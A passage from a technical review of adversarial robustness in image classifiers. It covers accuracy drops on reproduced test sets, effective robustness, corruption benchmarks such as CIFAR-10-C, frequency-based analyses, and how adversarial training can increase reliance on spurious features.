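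To correct for the bias, they estimated how accurate the models would be if the new images had the same selection frequencies as the originals. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. That figure is still somewhat biased, because selection frequencies estimated from forty workers are also noisy. A standard statistical correction, which estimates the bias from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. They ultimately estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 remain unexplained.

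So features that stopped predicting can explain at most a few points of the drop in accuracy on images that people find equally easy. This correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, whose images Recht and colleagues selected differently. When they tested people on the images that models found hardest in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the average person did about equally well on both sets.

Harder images would also explain why the models fall on a line. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

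accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On both test sets, the probit (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ) of a classifier's accuracy is linear in its skill, so the two probits are also linear in each other. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as before, every classifier's probit falls by the same amount, whichever features it uses. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. For the seven models in Recht and colleagues' summary, the probit falls by between 0.42 and 0.47, although accuracy drops by anywhere from 2.9 to 12.5 points.

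### Measuring robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A fair comparison has to take account of what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that we would expect from a standard model with the same original accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtain β by fitting a line to the results of standard models, after rescaling the accuracies in much the same way as the probit does. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ρ that measures a feature's usefulness.)

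Suppose a standard model's accuracy falls from 76% to 63% on new photographs, and an adversarially trained model's falls from 62% to 49%. If the fitted line predicts 49% for a model that starts at 62%, the second model's effective robustness is 49 − 49 = 0, which means it did as well on the new photographs as expected of an ordinary model with the same original accuracy.

Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness as a modified model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the original model's. If the adversarially trained model is a modified version of the standard one, its relative robustness is 49 − 63 = −14 points. The standard model is more accurate on the new photographs.

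Both measures are necessary because a useless change can produce high effective robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that replacing some of a model's answers with random ones can lift it above the line. If we replace 14.5% of the answers from the best CIFAR-10 model in the table above with randomly chosen classes, its accuracy falls to 85.6% on the old test set and 83.1% on the new one. The random-features model also scores 85.6% on the old set but only 73.1% on the new one. The random answers raise the better model's effective robustness by about ten points but lower its accuracy on the new images by more than twelve.

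### Adversarially trained models under natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these, 78 had standard training and 86 had some change meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Another 30 were trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The conditions included seven natural shifts, many corruptions, and attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the max norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

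Among models without standard training, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.26 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and 0.30 and 0.36 on two sets of frames taken from videos.

These correlations are a rough measure of what adversarial training does, because they also include models changed in other ways. A model that learned from a billion extra photographs may do well on ImageNetV2 and badly under attack, which lowers the correlation without involving adversarial training. Errors in measuring resistance to attacks would also lower the correlation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, warn that such evaluations often overestimate a model's robustness. But Taori and colleagues also found several individual models that resisted attacks well and had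 little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Adversarial training did help in another kind of test. For each chosen video frame, Taori and colleagues looked at up to twenty neighbouring frames that people had judged similar to it, and counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any of them. This resembles an attack limited to frames that the camera recorded. The table shows the average results for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the two video collections. The last row shows the result for one larger adversarially trained model on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

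| Test images | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | +4.3 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | +3.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R, one model | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

On the video frames, the adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than their starting accuracy predicts, but they started so much lower that the standard ResNet-50 was still more accurate on average. Their effective robustness is plausible, since neighbouring frames differ slightly and adversarial training prepares a model for slight changes. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained model improved by both measures. Adversarial training can therefore help with a large natural shift, though ImageNet-R's pictures of paintings and sculptures are a special kind of new data.

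Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only change that improved effective robustness on several of the natural shifts. But the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

These results concern ordinary accuracy on the new images. Adversarial accuracy can also fall under a shift. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. In the invented example of cows and camels, the adversarial accuracy of the classifier that follows the background therefore falls from 95% to at most 50% at the zoos.

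### When does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy on new images?

Effective robustness is only meaningful if standard models follow a clear trend. To test how common such trends are, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted the probits of the models' accuracies before and after various shifts. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the shifted results that a straight line explains.

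| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, to later years and the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new camera traps (pretrained models) | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new camera traps (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues ran detailed tests on CIFAR-10 and another reproduction of its test set. Training for longer, changing the settings or using as little as 1% of the training images changed a model's accuracy on both test sets, but the two accuracies still fell on the same line. They add that, in earlier studies, adversarial training had not raised accuracy above the standard trend on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the satellite images.

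They also give a mathematical setting that shows how a model can be vulnerable to attacks and still follow the line. Each image is a point in d dimensions, and its label y is +1 or −1. The points with label y are scattered around the centre y·μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ),

where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the spread to γσ. The accuracy becomes

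Φ( (α/γ) · θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ ).

The first term is the old probit multiplied by α/γ. Because α/γ is the same for every classifier, this term produces the line. The second term is the classifier's distance from the line. It depends on θ·Δ/‖θ‖, which measures how closely the shift Δ aligns with the classifier's weights θ. For a random direction, this alignment typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. An adversary who knows the weights can point Δ directly against them, which makes the alignment −1, about 55 times the typical magnitude for a random direction.

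A shift in a random direction will therefore rarely do what an attack does. Natural shifts aren't aimed at the classifier, but their direction may not be random either. In the example of cows and camels, the move to the zoos happens to remove both the scanner mark and the background that the standard classifier relies on.

The linear trend does not hold for some real data. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in images of tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals is therefore very little help in predicting accuracy at the new one, and models that appear equally good may have learned quite different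 features. The trend also fails for some image corruptions.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make more accurate models do worse than less accurate ones after a distribution shift. They add that this can also happen when spurious features overshadow the more complex core ones.

More recent work has looked for training methods that do better than the trend predicts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests classifiers that learn how probable each image is given a label, then use Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. The idea is that such a model has to account for the whole image, so it can't stop learning once it has found a spurious feature that predicts the label. On Camelyon17, the generative classifier scored 98.3% on the training hospitals and 90.8% on the new one,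 compared with 95.2% and 78.3% for a standard model. The paper reports effective robustness on a dataset of faces and one of online comments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. On its other two benchmarks, the generative models followed the usual trend but were more accurate both before and after the shift.

The paper describes these classifiers as the first "algorithmic approach" to show effective robustness, although Taori and colleagues had already measured it in adversarially trained models on ImageNet-R. It also cites Taori and colleagues for the claim that adversarial robustness does not translate to robustness under distribution shift. This claim fairly summarizes the results on ImageNetV2 but is too strong for those on the video frames and ImageNet-R.

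### Models that learned only from the perturbations

The relabelled-image models of Ilyas and colleagues scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1. To predict these scores from accuracy on the original test set, the probit is a better guide than the straight-line formula for CIFAR-10, which comes from models with original accuracies of at least 83% and would predict about 1% for the fixed-target model. Lowering each model's probit by 0.45, as for the ordinary models, gives predictions of about 46% and 27%. Both models did clearly better than that, by margins much larger than the sampling error of about two points for a test set of 2,000 images.

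This doesn't show that non-robust features are unusually stable, because there are two other possible explanations. Models trained on different images can follow a different trend, and these two models learned from perturbed images with mostly wrong labels. Miller and colleagues found that models trained only on ImageNet score higher on a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set than the usual trend predicts from their scores on the original. It may also be that a model that makes many errors for reasons unrelated to an image's difficulty has less accuracy to lose when the images get harder. If we replaced enough of the best ordinary model's answers with random ones to lower its score on the old set to the fixed-target model's, it would score about 42.6% on the new set, almost as much as the fixed-target model.

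But both explanations concern only the distance from the trend. The fixed-target model still did far better than guessing on photographs that Recht and colleagues selected independently, so what it learned from the perturbations does predict the labels of those photographs.

### What a shared drop says about the cause

Non-robust features are unlikely to be the main cause of standard models' accuracy drops on the reproduced test sets. If they were, models that rely less on these features should score above the line. The CIFAR-10 model of this kind that Recht and colleagues tested did not, and resistance to attacks didn't predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The fixed-target model, which had little to rely on except non-robust features, lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Harder images better explain the drop on ImageNetV2, because they affect both standard and robust models and account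 for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

A shared drop in accuracy doesn't completely rule out non-robust features as a cause, however, because two models can lose accuracy for different reasons. In the example of cows and camels, the standard classifier takes a majority vote among the background, the fine pattern and the scanner mark, while the classifier with the best adversarial accuracy uses only the background.

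| What changes | Standard classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 95% |
| Scanners only | 95% | 95% |
| Backgrounds only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, as at the zoos | 72.5% | 50% |

At the zoos, both classifiers do much worse, and the one that ignores non-robust features loses more. Relying on the scanner mark, a non-robust feature, still hurt the standard classifier, which would have scored 95% at the zoos if the mark had kept its correlation with the label. The first and last rows alone don't show this harm. Similarly, a model trained adversarially on real data could gain from ignoring unstable fine patterns but lose as much from relying more on backgrounds, which would hide the benefit.

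## Do they do worse on noisy, blurred and foggy images?

Standard models, which use non-robust features, do much worse than adversarially trained models on noisy images and on some kinds of blur, but better on foggy and low-contrast images. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet photographs, adversarial training has helped much less.

### How researchers build corrupted test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C by degrading existing test images by computer. They used 15 types of corruption in four groups:

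- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption from image to image, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test sets are meant to measure how well models handle degradations that weren't in their training data. They supply four extra types, such as speckle noise, for choosing a model's settings.

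Unlike an attack, a corruption is the same for every model, and accuracy on it is averaged over images rather than measured in the worst case. But corruptions usually change an image much more than an attacker is allowed to.

A corruption also leaves the correlation between background and label intact, even though it can make the background harder to see. A cow in a foggy photograph still stands on grass, and the program adds fog to cows and camels alike.

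The invented example of cows and camels shows both differences. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each of the four numbers. The noise flips the sign of the fine pattern in about 31% of photographs, which lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses the pattern from 95% to 67%. An attacker with a limit of 0.2 would lower it to zero. The background is +1 or −1, so the noise almost never flips its sign, and a classifier that uses the background stays at 95%. A noisy test set would reveal the weakness of the fine pattern, but not that the background shortcut fails at the zoos.

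### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Noise and attacks are more closely related than these differences suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a model makes even a few errors on noisy images, we should expect adversarial examples very close to the original images.

Their argument starts with a classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance d from a correctly classified image. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image contains. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

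μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. For an image of n numbers, the noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who moves the image directly towards the boundary therefore needs a change about 24 times shorter than the noise on CIFAR-10, and nearly 170 times shorter on the larger image.

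The formula also implies that keeping all errors far away would be hard. For the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵, even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6).

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the σ at which a model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used an attack to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They did this for standard and noise-trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained model deviated the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than a flat boundary would imply.

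In one of their ImageNet examples, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts that the boundary with the poodle class is 0.246 away from the photograph, and an attack targeting that class found an error at 0.189. But an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, so even when the prediction for one class is good, errors in another class can be much closer.

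The flat-boundary assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose a model is right about everything within a distance of 5 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with a σ of 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, so the model would get nearly every noisy copy wrong even though the nearest error is 5 away. A thin spike of errors could also reach almost to the image but take up so little space that random noise almost never lands in it.

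Ford and colleagues found an exception on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Under Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3), an adversarially trained model was 78.2% accurate and a standard model 96.9%. Under noise that blackens random pixels, the adversarially trained model was 27.5% accurate and the standard model 81.4%. The adversarially trained model seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but does not help against large ones. The rounding also makes the decision boundary far from flat.

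A theorem about the noisy images themselves requires no assumption about the boundary. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound is the same expression as before, because a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. The five models that Ford and colleagues compared with the bound were already close to it. A model can therefore withstand larger attacks on noisy images only if it makes fewer errors in noise.

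They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had only made the errors harder for an attack to find, without moving them further away. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

All this describes where a model's errors lie without identifying which features cause them. It is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because a model that depends on faint patterns would be vulnerable to both noise and attacks. But it doesn't cover fog or blur, which are not random noise.

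### Fine detail and broad patterns

We can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves capture broad, gradual changes, such as from sky to ground, and high-frequency waves capture fine detail, such as fur. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used this description to explain why training methods that improve accuracy on noisy images can reduce it on foggy ones.

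Their main test measures a model's sensitivity to each frequency separately. They scale a single wave pattern to a fixed ℓ2 length, add it to or subtract it from test images, and record the model's error rate. Repeating this for every wave gives a map of the frequencies that increase the model's errors.

When Yin and colleagues added waves with an L2 norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images, the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the model much less sensitive to the higher frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had the same effect. On random noise made up of only the lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the error rate of either of the other two models.

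This fits the results on corrupted images. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has far more fine detail than a natural image. Many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad patterns.

Models can classify many images from fine detail alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images that kept only the high frequencies. These images look almost blank to people unless amplified, but the models reached about 50% accuracy on the 1,000 classes. Models given only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, scored above 30%.

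Yin and colleagues think these faint high-frequency patterns are probably related to the features Ilyas and colleagues found. The experiment supports this without using any attack to create the patterns. But it shows only that a model can learn from the patterns when it has nothing else, not how much an ordinary model uses them. The experiment also did not measure whether small changes can reverse the patterns, which must be true for them to count as non-robust features.

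Yin and colleagues tested the effect of removing fine detail more directly, by training a CIFAR-10 model with a filter in front that removes high frequencies. The filter raised accuracy from 57% to 88% on frosted-glass blur and from 73% to 92% on pixelated images, but lowered it from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast changes. Adversarial training produces a similar pattern, although here no one perturbed the training images to mislead the model.

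Filtering out the very lowest frequencies had the opposite effect on ImageNet. The model with this filter was more accurate than the standard model in fog (65% against 57%) and less accurate in Gaussian noise (40% against 45%). So using fine detail makes a model vulnerable to noise but can help it in fog.

The frequency account doesn't fully explain the effect of fog. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a model on it. The model became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images contain most of their information at low frequencies.

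Non-robust features are also not the same as fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained model mainly change lower frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples harm standard models, while the low and middle frequencies harm adversarially trained ones. A filter that removes fine detail therefore can't be expected to stop attacks, even if it helps with blur.

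### The loss in fog and low contrast

Ford and colleagues measured the loss on CIFAR-10-C using an adversarially trained model published by other researchers. During training, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

| Corruption | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% |
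| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% |

The drop from 85.7% to 55.3% is for the most severe change of contrast, although at least one discussion of this work attributes it to fog. The drop in the most severe fog is slightly larger, at 32 points.

Part of each difference between the models on altered images comes from their different accuracy on unaltered ones. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained model scored 87.3% on unaltered images, and their standard model scored 96.3%. When the brightness was changed, they scored 87.1% and 94.9%, so the adversarially trained model did worse only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. In fog, averaged over the five severities, the adversarially trained model fell almost 15 points to 72.6%, while the standard model fell only about 6 points to 90.0%, and lower initial accuracy can't explain the larger drop.

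The loss on contrast is less consistent. The adversarially trained model averaged 77% across severities in both papers, but the standard model averaged 92% in Ford and colleagues' tests and 82% in Yin and colleagues'. Compared with its score on unaltered images, Yin and colleagues' standard model lost slightly more than their adversarially trained one.

Neither paper tested adversarial training on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues explain that no suitable ImageNet model was publicly available at the time.

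### Training against smaller attacks

Adversarial training can improve overall accuracy on corrupted images when the attacks used in training are small. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained CIFAR-10 models with different limits on the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 1/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7%, compared with 74.5% for a standard model. With the usual limit of 8/255, it was 73.8%. The effect of adversarial training on corruptions had been disputed for several years, and the common view was that it made no difference or did harm. The paper points out that earlier researchers had mostly tested published models without adjusting the size of the attacks used in training.

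The next table shows their results by corruption, averaged over the five severities. The two middle columns are for models trained adversarially with ℓ2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues used the 0.5 limit. The last column is for a model trained with Gaussian noise added to half of its images.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial, 0.1 | Adversarial, 0.5 | Noise on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
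| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 87.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 87.2% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
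| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 78.7% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The standard model is far behind on noise and frosted-glass blur, but only slightly behind on motion and defocus blur. It does better than all the others on fog and contrast changes. The best limit also depends on the corruption, with 0.05 best for frost and 0.5 best for impulse noise.

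Adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images and on images with changed contrast at every limit Kireev and colleagues tried. Even with a limit of 0.01, accuracy on foggy images fell from 88.5% to 86.7%, and it fell steadily as the limit grew, reaching 54.1% with a limit of 1. This is good evidence that adversarial training itself causes the loss, since the other settings stayed the same.

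The gains on other corruptions are harder to explain. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C typically have an ℓ2 size about ten times the limit of 0.1, so the mathematical link between attacks and shifts doesn't cover them. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the flat-boundary argument may apply to them too. If training moves the nearest errors further away, it may also reduce errors in typical directions at a much greater distance.

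### Does training on noise work as well?

Training on noise is a simpler way to make a model less sensitive to fine detail, but if every training image contains Gaussian noise of the same scale, the model can do worse on images with less noise or none. Kireev and colleagues call this "σ-overfitting". It happens because nearly all the noise vectors have about the same length, and the model learns to handle noise of that length. Adding noise to only half of the images largely prevents this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it penalises errors at any distance up to the limit.

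They also compared the methods on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. "Corrupted" in the table means the average over all 15 corruption types and five severity levels.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, best ℓ2 limit | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
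| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

Adding noise to half of the training images gives the best average on both datasets, but the comparison favours this method because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test. When the three noise types are left out of CIFAR-10-C, noise training and adversarial training do about equally well, with averages of 83.9% and 83.8% over the other twelve corruptions, compared with about 80% for standard training.

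On ImageNet-100, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.9 points, so the large gains on CIFAR-10 may be weak evidence about models for larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues chose the attack limit that worked best on these same corruptions, but choosing it on separate corruptions gave the same limit.

Noise training helped more on ImageNet-100, but it did not help on every kind of new image. On ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions of the ImageNet-100 classes, the model trained with noise on half of its images scored 32.6%, while the standard model scored 33.2%.

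Results on ImageNet-C also depend on JPEG compression, which can hide much of the benefit and harm of noise training in the published files. Ford and colleagues found that a noise-trained model scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images. In the most severe fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 11 points on uncompressed images but by only about 3 on the published files.

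Other methods improve accuracy on nearly all corruptions without training on attacks or random noise. AutoAugment, for example, applies a learned mixture of transformations to the training images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations, because they resemble the test corruptions, and trained a CIFAR-10 model with the rest. The model averaged 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast changes, and did better than the standard model on every corruption except pixelation. High accuracy on corrupted images therefore does not reliably show that a model was trained to withstand attacks.

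### Why one average score hides the pattern

Many papers summarise a model's results on all the corruptions in one number. The simplest is mean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead proposed the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they divide the model's total error over the five severities by that of a baseline model, then average the ratios across the 15 corruptions. They used AlexNet, an early deep network, as the baseline, but any model would work.

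Adversarial training can improve one of the two averages while worsening the other. In Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, it raised mean accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the mCE, where lower is better, from 100 to 108. Their baseline was the standard model, so its mCE is 100 by definition.

Two corruptions show how this happens. Adversarial training reduced the error on frosted-glass blur from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46, but raised the error in fog from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.73. Mean accuracy over the two improved by 3 points, but the average ratio was 1.59, or 59% worse than the baseline. The mCE weights fog more heavily because the standard model made few errors there.

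Even an average within one group of corruptions can hide a loss on one of them. In Kireev and colleagues' detailed results, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 limit is 11 points less accurate than standard training in fog. Gains on snow and frost nearly cancel this loss, so the average over the four weather corruptions is about half a point lower than for standard training. The paper nevertheless says that this adversarial training helps on each of the four groups.

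An average also depends on which corruptions the test includes. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score weights all 15 equally. For a camera that often operates in fog, a model with a better average could be the worse choice. A better score may also just reflect higher accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but corruptions increased its error slightly more on average than AlexNet's.

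Recent papers still use these summaries. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained models by their average accuracy over 19 types of corruption and reports an improvement of 0.57%. A ten-point loss in fog would lower such an average by only about half a point. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses the mCE to evaluate a ResNet-50 adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. That training limited perturbations to 0.03, close to the 8/255 limit that gave such poor results on CIFAR-10-C.

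### Direct tests of non-robust features

As with newly collected photographs, most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of non-robust features. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) states that no earlier work "explicitly models robust or non-robust features" to understand how corruptions affect models. It also notes that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several explanations based on models' general biases, such as relying on texture more than shape.

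The medical-image experiments in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* come closer to a direct test, because they used models that had learned only from non-robust features. These models did well above chance on ordinary test images, whether the attack limit was 4/255 or 8/255, but mostly fell to slightly above chance on corrupted images. This supports the view that non-robust features are fragile under corruptions as well as under attack. A similar experiment on photographs, with separate results for each corruption, could show whether non-robust features also fail in fog or partly explain why standard models do better there.

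## Does adversarial training make models rely more on shortcuts?

Adversarial training often makes image classifiers rely more on backgrounds, most clearly when the training attacks are limited in ℓ2 norm. When they are limited in max norm, the results are mixed, and reliance on spurious features sometimes falls. Nearly all the evidence from real networks comes from Moayeri and colleagues' 2022 tests of ImageNet classifiers.

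In the cow and camel example, the classifier with the best adversarial accuracy relied on the background because the attacker could not flip it. Moayeri and colleagues found another reason for a classifier to use a spurious feature, and this reason applies even if an attacker can change that feature as easily as a core one.

### How an attack penalises large weights

Their analysis uses linear regression, in which the label is a number instead of a class. An input is a list of features X, all normally distributed, and the label is

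Y = ⟨X, θ\*⟩ + W.

Here ⟨X, θ\*⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by θ\*, and W is random noise. The weights θ\* are zero for every spurious feature, so the label depends only on the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones, and therefore with the label, but they add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide.

A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the prediction changes by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest change that an attacker with limit ε can cause is ε‖θ‖\_q, where ‖θ‖\_q is the "dual norm" of the weights. The attacker can choose the direction that makes the existing error worse, so

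max over δ of |Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩| = |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖\_q.

The dual norm depends on how we measure the attack:

- For an ℓ2 attack, it is the ℓ2 norm of the weights.
- For a max-norm attack, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.
- For an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight.

The error without an attack is normally distributed around zero. If its standard deviation is s, its average absolute value is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s. Squaring the attacked error and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

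s² + 2·0.80·ε·s·‖θ‖\_q + ε²‖θ‖\_q².

Without an attack, only s² remains, and the best weights are θ\*. Large weights increase the loss under attack, so a smaller norm can lower the total loss even if the ordinary error rises. Moving some weight onto a correlated spurious feature is one way to make this tradeoff.

### A case with two features

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so θ\* = (1, 0). The attacker can change the features by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

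The weights (1, 0) have an s of 0.1 and a norm of 1. Their adversarial loss is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.34, most of which comes from the attack. For the weights (0.6, 0.4), the ordinary squared error is

s² = 0.4² + 0.4² − 2·0.9·0.4² + 0.1² = 0.042.

This is about four times the error of (1, 0), but the norm falls to √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72 and the adversarial loss to 0.29.

A model could also reduce its norm by shrinking the core weight while still ignoring the spurious feature. The best weights that ignore it are about (0.93, 0), with a loss of 0.32. The best weights overall, about (0.69, 0.25), use the spurious feature.

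| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ2 attack | Max-norm attack | No attack, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| (0.69, 0.25) | 0.029 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.042 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The last column shows how a distribution shift that removes the correlation between the two features affects the loss without any attack. The loss of the weights (0.6, 0.4) rises from 0.042 to 0.33, while the loss of the weights that ignore the spurious feature does not rise.

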